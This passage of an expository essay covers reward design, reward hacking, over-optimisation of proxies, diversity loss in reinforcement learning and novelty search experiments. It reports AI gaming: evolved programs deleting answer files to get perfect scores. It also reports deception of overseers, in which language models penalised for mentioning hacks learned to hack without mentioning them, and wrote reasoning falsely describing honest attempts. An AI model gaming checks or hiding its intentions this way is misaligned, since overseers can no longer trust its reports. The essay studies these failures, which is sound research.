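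The second check is a control in which the program chooses parents at random and everything else stays the same. If the directed search does no better than this control, its score is not helping, and if it does worse, the score is probably deceptive. Lehman and Stanley included such a control in their maze experiments, and Earle and colleagues used a random baseline to show that their models' choices added little. Woolley and Stanley had no equivalent, so we cannot tell from their results whether the score was deceptive or just unhelpful.

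After that, a designer can run a small pilot of both kinds of search, giving each the same number of evaluations. It is best to test several versions of the problem, from easy to fairly hard, because the argument about ambition concerns what happens as difficulty grows. The pilot should also include at least one change of network or algorithm, because the same pixel score failed on one wiring of the Skull network and succeeded on another.

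Small pilots can mislead. If a search fails in all five runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Twenty failures in twenty runs lower that limit to 14%. The designer should also decide beforehand what would count as success for the open-ended search. If only the stated goal is useful, interesting by-products should not count. If the designer would be happy with any of a hundred different results, scoring both searches on just one of them would repeat the mistake of expecting Picbreeder to produce a second Skull.

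## Turning a goal into a reward and choosing how hard to optimise it

A designer who decides to pursue a goal needs a score that a program can calculate. Sometimes the program can measure the goal directly, for example by checking whether a chess game was won or a proof is valid. More often, measuring the goal is slow, expensive or dangerous, so the designer uses a proxy, a more practical measurement that usually rises and falls with the goal. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, argues that even a classifier's accuracy is nearly always a proxy. Amazon's tool for rating job applicants was one example.

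### Scores that miss the goal

Lehman distinguishes two faults in a score. The first is leaving out a side effect, as when a robot crosses a room as intended but knocks over a vase. The second is reward hacking, in which a cleaning robot that earns a point for every mess it cleans may learn to make messes, so the office never gets clean. A penalty for broken vases may fix the first robot, but the second needs a different measurement, such as how clean the office is at the end of the day.

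*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of reward hacking from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored each by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or a snake-like crawl. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, which moved them quite fast for ten seconds, and some added a somersault. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

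Repairing a score can leave a new loophole. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, but some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. The highest-scoring creatures now had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which scored almost ten times as well as earlier jumps. Krcah discovered this only by watching them.

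GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving patches, scores a patch by how many tests the patched software passes. One test for a sorting program checked that the output was in order. A patch that always returned an empty list passed, since an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score compared the output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all the other candidates got perfect scores. (Coding agents that modify themselves have since produced similar hacks.)

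Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how often such surprises happen. Doing a short run first and looking at what the top-scoring candidates do is an easy precaution, and it would have exposed all of these hacks. Looking is especially worthwhile when the score jumps suddenly.

### Training on the right objective can backfire

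*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether designers who know exactly how much harm each kind of mistake does should build that into the loss. Its example is a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, where missing a case is assumed to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The usual approach is to multiply the loss on pneumonia cases by 99 during training. The alternative is to train with an ordinary loss, which ignores this difference, and account for it afterwards. If the network then gives a probability q of pneumonia, and a false alarm counts as a harm of 1, raising the alarm has an expected harm of 1 − q and not raising it has an expected harm of 99q. The alarm should therefore be raised whenever q is above 1%.

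Autor and colleagues trained the network with and without the weights and judged both versions by the weighted loss. The version trained without the weights, with its predictions adjusted afterwards, did better in every run and after every pass through the training data. They found the same kind of failure in a standard image-classification task with a different type of network.

Their explanation is that a classifier does two jobs. It learns how likely pneumonia is, given the image, and it chooses what to output, given that likelihood. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but weaken the incentive for learning. With the common logarithmic loss, the output that minimises the weighted loss is

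$$p = \frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}$$

With the weighted loss, the network outputs 92% for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance. Because these outputs are so close, learning to tell the X-rays apart lowers the loss by a smaller percentage. Suppose half of a set of X-rays have a 10% chance of pneumonia, half have a 50% chance, and the network at first treats them all as having a 30% chance. Learning to separate them lowers the ordinary loss by 17%, but the weighted loss by only 11%.

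These results cover two applications, and Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighted losses have improved results on other benchmarks. A designer can easily try both. The weighted loss accurately expressed what the designer wanted, but the best score for judging the finished product may differ from the best score for guiding the search. Lehman and Stanley make the same criticism of ambitious objectives.

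### Rewarding results or steps

When a task takes many steps, the designer can reward only the result or also the individual steps. Suppose a language model writes a ten-line solution to a mathematics problem and makes a mistake in line four. An outcome reward marks the whole solution wrong, while a step reward marks the first three lines right and the fourth wrong, which gives the training algorithm much more information. A step reward can also penalise a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

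In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared judging a solution step by step with judging it by its final answer. They trained a model for each method, using about 800,000 human labels for the step judge. Each model picked the most promising of 1,860 solutions to each problem. The step judge picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems, and the outcome judge for 72.4%. The experiment used the judges only to select solutions, not as rewards for further training. A year earlier, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had found that outcome rewards did about as well as step rewards on the final answers to grade-school problems, with less labelling. To get the reasoning right as well, they needed either step labels or a trained judge that imitated such labels.

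A step judge is expensive and is also another proxy. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried step judges while developing its reasoning model R1 and abandoned them. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct, and they said that a trained judge inevitably led to reward hacking. R1's reasoning training relied mainly on checking final answers instead.

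Both kinds of reward belong to directed search, since they measure whether a candidate is on course for a stated goal. Step rewards require the designer to know more about the route to the goal. To reward steps towards the Picbreeder Skull, for instance, someone would have had to know in advance that a crescent was a good start. An open-ended search can keep the crescent without anyone knowing what it will lead to.

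### Hints that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Rewards for final results are often so rare that a learner never finds one. A robot that wanders at random through a large building may not reach the exit once in a million attempts. Designers therefore add small rewards for apparent progress. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer. They set no penalty for moving away, so the cyclist learned to ride in circles, collecting a reward each time it moved closer.

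Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add hints without this problem. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising it is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount, the factor by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay. Over a run of T steps, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so everything between the start and the end cancels:

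$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential at the end is zero, the hints add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every way of behaving gains the same amount, so the best one stays the best. For example, if a robot starts five steps from an exit, with no discount and a potential equal to minus its distance from the exit, each step towards the exit adds 1 and each step away subtracts 1. The hints total 5 on any route to the exit, however many detours it includes, and 0 on any loop back to the same place.

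Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any hint without this form changes the best behaviour in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can therefore safely use only hints of this form.

The theorem covers only the best possible behaviour, which a real search may never find. A potential that counts the correct stickers on a Rubik's Cube would not change what a perfect solver does, but it could keep a learner stuck near cubes that only look almost solved. The theorem also applies when the best-scoring behaviour is a hack. If falling over is the best way to score well on speed, it remains the best way after any number of potential-based hints.

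An evolutionary algorithm that uses only each candidate's total score may gain nothing from such hints. If every run starts in the same place and ends with a potential of zero, the hints add the same amount to every total, so the ranking doesn't change. The hints help reinforcement learning because it uses the rewards at individual steps to work out which actions to make more likely.

### Penalising what a model writes

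Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they openly mention a hack in it. Developers may be tempted to penalise such passages. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when training acts directly on the written reasoning.

In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes figures from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

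In a comparable Google run, the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model in the other run to stop mentioning them. It is only one small run, but it agrees with earlier work. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks, and it learned to cheat without revealing the intention.

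A designer who penalises such passages wants fewer hacks, but the penalty directly encourages reasoning that does not mention them. People who monitor the model can then no longer rely on its reasoning, because training has pushed that reasoning to look innocent. This would also make it harder to answer the separate question of whether a model has come to seek reward for its own sake.

### When to stop improving a proxy

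Even a good proxy usually becomes a worse guide to the goal as a search optimises it harder, a problem called over-optimisation. At first, candidates that score better on the proxy are also better by the goal. Later, the search has used up most of the easy improvements, and more and more of the gain in proxy score comes from cases where the proxy and the goal differ.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are networks trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Having people judge the results at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, then trained smaller reward models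 on those labels as proxies.

They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the program keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the program changes the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

To measure how far each method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses. It is zero if the models are identical. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

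$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the true reward well, with a and b depending on the proxy and on the method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The first curve has slope a − 2bd, so it rises to a peak at d = a/(2b), where the true reward is a²/(4b), and then falls. At twice that distance, d = a/b, all the improvement is gone. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4, and the formula for n gives about 147 samples. Choosing the best of a thousand would give a higher proxy score but a worse response. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The values of a and b differ between the methods, so the two peaks cannot be compared by using the same numbers in both formulas.

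Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both made over-optimisation milder, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter language model did not over-optimise more than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, and both reached their peaks at almost the same distance.

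Random errors in the proxy would explain only part of this. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise follow bell curves with equal spread, then the true reward would rise half as fast as the proxy but never fall. Since it did fall, the proxies must have had some other kind of error, such as consistently overrating certain bad responses that the starting model seldom wrote.

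*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, also over-optimise. The curve found earlier for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Correcting their known tendency to favour long answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The model ended up closer to its starting point, but its true reward at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. A more recent paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reports that models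 trained with a KL penalty still learned to hack, while their written reasoning falsely described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty may have preserved this innocent-looking reasoning because it discourages departures from the starting model's way of writing.

Designers therefore need to measure the real goal occasionally. They might ask people to rate a few hundred responses at intervals during training, and keep the version of the model from just before the ratings start to fall. The ratings have to stay out of the reward, because otherwise they become part of the proxy.

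### Losing rare solutions

Mathematics and programming seem to avoid this difficulty, because a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at each problem, often eight, and a checker marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This removes the reward model and its errors, although the checker can still reward a wrong argument that ends in the correct number. But the score measures only the average attempt, so a model can improve it while losing the ability to solve some problems at all.

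Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on a single attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose that before training, a model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt. After training, it has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four.

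| Attempts (k) | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.60 |

The trained model is clearly the better choice for a single attempt per problem. With nine or more attempts, the untrained model is better, provided a checker can pick out the right answer.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions given this kind of training, on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained versions solved more problems at small k, but the originals overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more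 of them at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved, to check whether the original model was just guessing numbers until one was right. At least one attempt had correct reasoning throughout for 24 of the original model's 25 problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model, so guessing does not explain most of the original model's successes on these problems. They also increased the randomness of the trained model until its output was as varied as the original's. This helped a little, but the trained model still fell short, so changing this setting after training does not fully reverse the loss.

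They concluded that current training of this kind makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not teach it new ways of reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports much of this. It examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training when it always chose the likeliest next word, but got right after training. Given 64 random attempts at each problem, the model could solve all 29 even before training. Longer training did produce a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

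Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interpret the same decline differently in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of success is probably near 1/8. It is then practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256. But the training still favours the solutions the model already produces most often, and can make rare ones less likely, including those that other problems need. Most standard training goes into such problems. A fall in pass@256 therefore shows only that the losses exceeded any gains.

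Early in training, the model learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. This is striking because every attempt on such a problem is wrong when the update is made, so the update can only make those wrong answers less likely and shift probability to other answers.

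Their argument slightly overstates how settled a problem is after one success, though this does not affect their experiment. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will succeed at least once in eight tries about 8% of the time, and its pass@256 is 92%, which leaves some room for improvement.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new solution. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in two, it has for practical purposes discovered that solution, even though the original model could eventually have produced it. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof. Yue and colleagues avoid absurdly large values of k and argue from what the original models can do in a few hundred or a few thousand attempts. This supports their claim for the models and training runs they tested, but larger runs may behave differently.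 They suggest longer training and tasks with many rounds of interaction as possible ways past the limit.

How much reinforcement learning improves a model seems to depend a good deal on the strategies the model starts with. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers first taught models to solve artificial problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or with a mixture of both. Reinforcement learning then taught the mixed model which strategy suited each kind of problem. The other two improved for a while but levelled off at about 60% and 50% on harder problems, because they had no second strategy to choose.

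A designer can supply new reasoning from outside the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose in three model families. Because the teacher introduced the new reasoning, the result does not show that reinforcement learning alone would have found it.

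Stopping earlier is the simplest way to keep rare solutions. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, success on separate test problems stopped improving after about five passes through the training data. Fifteen more passes raised pass@1 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. A KL penalty is a poor substitute, because when Yue and colleagues added one, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 was much lower.

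The search method can change too. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that evolution strategies, which try out random changes to a network's parameters, leave a model able to solve a wider range of problems than the usual reinforcement learning algorithm does. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) keeps the usual algorithm but stores a varied set of the original model's correct solutions before training and mixes them in during training, so that the model forgets fewer of them.

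## Rewarding new behaviour instead of progress

A designer who suspects that every available score is deceptive can stop rewarding progress. Novelty search instead rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, in the hope that some of the new behaviours will be stepping stones to the goal. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced the method. Much of the evidence on it comes from simulated robots in mazes.

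### The procedure

Novelty search is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with an unusual score:

1. Choose the features that describe a behaviour and a way to measure the distance between two behaviours. For a robot in a maze, the features might be the coordinates of the place where it stops.
2. Run every candidate in the population and record its behaviour.
3. Score each candidate by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the population and the archive.
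4. Add a candidate's behaviour to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Check whether any candidate has reached the goal, and stop if one has.
6. Otherwise, breed from the highest-scoring candidates, mutate their offspring and return to step 2.

The goal appears only in step 5. The score in step 3 is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of candidate x.

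Suppose that k is 3 and that four earlier robots stopped at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (5,5). A new robot stops at (4,4). Its three nearest neighbours are 1.41, 5 and 5 units away, so it scores about 3.80. Another robot stops at (0.5,0.5), which is 0.71 units from each of its three nearest neighbours, so it scores about 0.71. Novelty search ranks the first robot higher. But if the goal is at (0,2), the first robot is 4.47 units from it and the second is 1.58, so a directed search would rank the second higher.

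A behaviour scores lower once the archive contains a similar one. A robot stopping at (4,4.5) would have scored 3.95 before the robot at (4,4) joined the archive, but scores only 2.31 afterwards. Without an archive, the population could drift back to places it had already visited and score as highly as it did the first time.

Novelty search treats the countless networks that drive a robot into the same corner as one behaviour, so it doesn't have to try every network until something works. Lehman and Stanley also argue that new behaviour becomes harder to find as the search goes on. At first, a robot can do something new by crashing into a different wall, but later it has to avoid walls to get anywhere new.

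### The maze experiments

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tests novelty search on a robot in two mazes. Six of the robot's sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and four show roughly which way the goal lies. A small neural network turns the readings into steering and speed, and NEAT, the algorithm used on Picbreeder, evolves the network. The directed search scores robots by how close to the goal they stop. Both mazes have dead ends that lead towards the goal, and in the hard maze the search has to pass through much worse scores before it can succeed.

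A third version gave robots random scores. Each version had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

| Score | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, mean evaluations | Hard maze, runs solved | Hard maze, mean evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 | 35,109 |
| Closeness to goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 | not given |
| Random | 21 | not given | 4 | not given |

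In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no more useful than giving random scores. In the medium maze, it clearly helped, but novelty search was three times faster and found simpler networks, with about 25 connections on average, compared with 67 when closeness was rewarded.

Lehman and Stanley attribute the failures to pursuing the objective, since nothing else about the algorithm changed. But the directed search used a poor score, because straight-line distance ignores the walls. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) tried a better score, which rewards robots for passing waypoints along the correct route. Directed search then took an average of 26,954 evaluations in the hard maze, compared with 33,320 for novelty search in the same study. Pursuing a goal therefore does no harm here if the designer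 knows the route to it. The real advantage of novelty search is that it did about as well without that knowledge.

A growing archive makes the score slower to compute, so Lehman and Stanley also tried limiting the archive to 250 entries, with each new entry replacing the oldest. With this limit, novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. It took 38,324 evaluations on average, which was not significantly different from the original result.

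Removing two of the outer walls hurt novelty search far more. Robots could leave the maze and score as novel by stopping farther and farther away in the empty space outside, without learning anything about corridors. Novelty search solved this version in five of 100 runs and the directed search in two, a difference too small to show that either method was better.

### A walking robot

Lehman and Stanley's other test used a simulated two-legged robot with six movable joint axes, whose only sensors detected when each foot touched the ground. The goal was to travel as far as possible in 15 seconds. This task is plausibly deceptive, because a robot that lunges forward and falls may travel further than one that has just begun to swing its legs in a useful rhythm. The directed search rewarded distance travelled. Novelty search rewarded new behaviour, defined by the robot's position at each second.

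Across 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for directed search. The best robots travelled 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the directed runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps.

The behaviour space probably helped novelty search here. On open ground, the places few robots have reached are mostly far from the start, so novelty search usually rewards a robot for walking further, even though it doesn't measure progress. In the maze without outer walls, the same tendency drew robots away from the goal.

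### The designer's knowledge of the goal

The choice of behaviour space brings some of the designer's knowledge of the goal back into the search. The maze's goal is a place, and Lehman and Stanley described each robot by the place where it stopped. If they had described robots by average speed or number of left turns, the search could have kept finding new behaviours without getting near the exit. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) calls the behaviour space central to the method and says that designers have to fit it to the problem using prior knowledge. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that this dependence on the designer's beliefs undermines novelty search as a way to explore.

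Still, the designer needs to know less than a good objective would require. Someone can know that position matters in a maze without knowing which positions lie on the route. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, describe this as knowing which features affect success but not how.

Lehman and Stanley varied how they described behaviour in the hard maze. Recording a robot's position 200 times during its run, instead of once at the end, made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into a grid and treating all positions in a square as identical did little harm until the squares became very large. With a four-by-four grid, the search took an average of 117,107 evaluations, about three times as many as with the original description. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in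 just 11 of 40 runs. Two robots at the same distance can be on opposite sides of a wall, so a robot in a useful position can get a low novelty score because another is in a dead end at the same distance.

Kistemaker and Whiteson used a simpler problem to find out when merging behaviours helps. Each candidate has four points that start in one corner of a 100-by-100 grid. The search has to move the first point to the opposite corner, and the other three are irrelevant. When the behaviour included all four points, 29 of 70 runs failed to reach the goal within two million evaluations. The search took 63,440 evaluations on average when the behaviour included only the first point.

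They then folded the grid so that each square and its mirror image counted as the same behaviour. Folding along the diagonal from start to goal pairs squares that are equally good starting points for reaching the goal, and this cut the average to 27,427 evaluations. Folding along the other diagonal makes the behaviour space just as small, but only six of 70 runs succeeded. This fold maps the goal onto the start, so a candidate that ends near the goal counts as the same behaviour as one that has barely moved.

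A good behaviour space therefore merges candidates whose descendants have similar prospects, which Kistemaker and Whiteson define as the probability of reaching a given score after some number of mutations. Nobody can calculate this probability for a realistic problem, and Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good behaviour space may be as difficult as solving the original problem.

Their maze results support this warning. They compared describing a robot by its final position with describing it by eight positions along its route. The final position worked better in the medium maze and about as well in the hard one, but much worse in a new star-shaped maze. Many robots in that maze got stuck in narrow corridors and stopped in almost the same places after taking different routes, so their final positions may have hidden important differences between them. This would have been hard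 to predict from looking at the mazes.

### Covering the behaviour space

Doncieux and colleagues (2019) argue in *Novelty search* that, in the long run, the method comes to resemble uniform random sampling of the behaviour space, with every reachable behaviour equally likely. A program cannot sample behaviours this way directly, because it can only choose a network's parameters and then see what the network does, and random parameters would mostly produce robots that hit the nearest wall.

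The hard maze is about 200 units square, and a robot succeeds if it stops within five units of the goal. That circle covers about 0.2% of the maze, so a program that could choose stopping places at random would need roughly 500 attempts. Novelty search took 35,109, so most of its effort evidently went into producing robots that could reach distant parts of the maze at all.

The theory also explains why large behaviour spaces are a problem. If success requires each feature to fall within a particular tenth of its range, uniform sampling needs about 100 attempts with two independent features and a million with six. Lehman and Stanley did not run into this problem when they recorded 200 positions, probably because a robot's position at one moment largely determines where it can be at the next. Kistemaker and Whiteson measured a high correlation between positions in the hard maze and proposed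 this explanation.

Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, point out that novelty search has its own aims, which are to reach distant regions and avoid leaving large gaps behind. They grew archives by mutating stored points and keeping only the mutants that were far enough from every point already stored. To measure coverage, they drew a ball around each stored point, with a radius of half the minimum distance between points. The balls filled about 43% of the region in two dimensions but only 0.5% in six, where the best possible arrangement would fill 37%. Breeding mainly from recent additions made the archive grow faster, but favouring them too strongly left gaps in the middle.

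Novelty search can get stuck even in a small space. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) identifies candidates with little capacity to produce varied offspring, and suggests that these may hinder novelty search much as dead ends hinder directed search. Lehman and Stanley's claim that novelty search is immune to local optima holds for optima created by an objective, but candidates like these may still trap the search.

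### What carries over to another maze

In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration* (2014), Velez and Clune tested whether novelty search had given robots skills they could use elsewhere or had only found the maze's exit by chance. They moved 50 robots that had solved the hard maze into a larger one, designed so that a robot repeating its old route would hit a wall. Even before any further evolution, these robots explored significantly more of the new maze than robots with random networks did. With further evolution, they also reached ten of 14 new goals significantly faster.

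Robots evolved for closeness to the goal did just as well, so this result does not show that rewarding novelty produces better skills. However, it took 306 runs to get 50 such robots, because most runs that rewarded closeness never solved the first maze.

*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) reports that novelty search also favours evolvable candidates, those whose offspring behave in many different ways. Their offspring are more likely to reach empty parts of the behaviour space. This may not help in a second maze, because a population can produce many different behaviours without producing the ones that maze requires. A designer who expects the task to change will learn more from a test on the second task than from a general measure of variety.

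### Choosing the settings

*Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) compared many versions of novelty search in six mazes, with 30 runs of each version per maze. The mazes varied in how misleading the distance to the goal was and in how much of the space was irrelevant to reaching it, from about 30% in a version of the hard maze to 99.5% in one with no outer boundary.

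In the experiments, varying the number of neighbours, k, widely had little effect, and 15 was a sensible default. Comparing each robot with the entire population, without an archive, gave the worst results. The average distance to all the other robots is greatest at the edges of the space, so this version probably kept sending robots there.

More surprisingly, adding randomly chosen behaviours to the archive worked better than adding the most novel ones. One likely reason is that a random sample reflects how often the search has visited each region, whereas an archive of the most novel behaviours mostly records the extremes. Searches with no archive also did reasonably well if k was small. How fast the archive grew made no significant difference.

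Novelty search benefited from lower mutation rates than Gomes and colleagues might have expected, since frequent changes to a network do not reliably produce new behaviour. It also worked about as well with a simple genetic algorithm as with NEAT, so it does not depend on starting with small networks and gradually enlarging them, as NEAT does. Enlarging networks gradually may still help by leading the search from simple behaviours to complex ones, as Lehman and Stanley had suggested.

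### Adding requirements and objectives

A designer can keep novelty search out of useless regions by setting a minimal criterion, a test that a candidate must pass to receive any credit for novelty. In the maze without outer walls, for example, the program could give a score of zero to any robot that stops outside the original boundary. Lehman and Stanley proposed such criteria in 2010. A minimal criterion restricts the search without ranking the candidates that pass, so a robot just inside the boundary can score as well as one beside the goal. If the criterion is so strict that no candidate in the first population passes, every candidate scores zero and selection is random.

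One variant gives novelty credit only to the half of the population closest to the goal, so the requirement gets stricter as the search improves. Gomes and colleagues found that this helped in mazes where distance to the goal was a fairly good guide, but did worse than pure novelty search in deceptive mazes. In those mazes, the robots on the right route were often in the half that got no credit.

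Pure novelty search has another weakness, which is that it has no reason to improve a good result once it finds one. *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) notes that it cannot exploit the rewards it comes across. The simplest remedy is to use novelty search to find a promising candidate and then improve it by directed search. Another is to combine the two scores throughout:

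$$s = (1-w)\,\tilde f + w\,\tilde\rho$$

Here f̃ is the candidate's score on the objective and ρ̃ its novelty, both rescaled to the same range, and w sets the weight of novelty.

A designer can avoid choosing a weight by keeping every candidate that no other candidate beats on both novelty and closeness to the goal. Of the two robots in the worked example, the one at (4,4) is more novel and the one at (0.5,0.5) is closer to the goal, so the search keeps both. A third robot at (0.4,0.4) would rank below the one at (0.5,0.5) because it would be less novel and further from the goal.

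In the six mazes, keeping the unbeaten candidates and weighting novelty and the objective equally each led to solutions in significantly more runs than using either score alone. Keeping the unbeaten candidates also explored the space almost as evenly as pure novelty search. Giving novelty 75% of the weight brought little benefit over pure novelty search.

Woolley and Stanley object to mixing novelty with the objective because this brings a deceptive objective back into the search. The results suggest this matters less than they feared when novelty has enough influence, but the right balance depends on the problem. In an earlier experiment by Jean-Baptiste Mouret in the same kind of maze, novelty alone found solutions fastest, while the mixture found more exact ones. A designer who doubts the objective can start with equal weights and also test pure novelty search in the pilot.

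### Letting people select

People can also steer a search without writing down an objective. Woolley and Stanley built a program that shows a person the routes of 12 robots at a time. The person selects promising robots, then chooses whether the program should produce ordinary mutated offspring, run a short novelty search from the selected robots, or try to improve them by directed search.

Six people familiar with evolutionary algorithms each solved both of Lehman and Stanley's mazes five times. In the hard maze they needed 7,481 evaluations on average, less than a quarter as many as novelty search alone. They made about 32 choices per solution and asked for a novelty search in 59% of those choices. A solution took under seven minutes, including the time people spent deciding, and the program was still 3.5 times faster than novelty search alone.

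The participants had a considerable advantage because they could see the whole maze. Woolley and Stanley used the waypoint score to check how much this explained, since it also contains the correct route. Search with that score still needed more than three times as many evaluations. They suggest that people noticed other signs of promise, such as a smooth path or the absence of pointless loops. That is plausible, but people could also change their criteria during a run and start again when they felt stuck, which was not possible with the waypoint score.

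*A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration* (Woolley and Stanley, 2014) added a version in which people selected robots without help from novelty search. Combining human selection with novelty search found solutions faster than this version too, so human selection alone does not explain the speed. It is not yet known whether human judgement is as useful on problems that people cannot understand at a glance.

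### Curiosity in reinforcement learning

Novelty search gives a candidate one score after its whole run. Reinforcement learning can reward novelty at every step, which helps when the ordinary reward is rare. Such a bonus is usually called a curiosity reward or intrinsic reward. A simple version counts how often the agent has been in a situation s and adds

$$r_{\text{bonus}}(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

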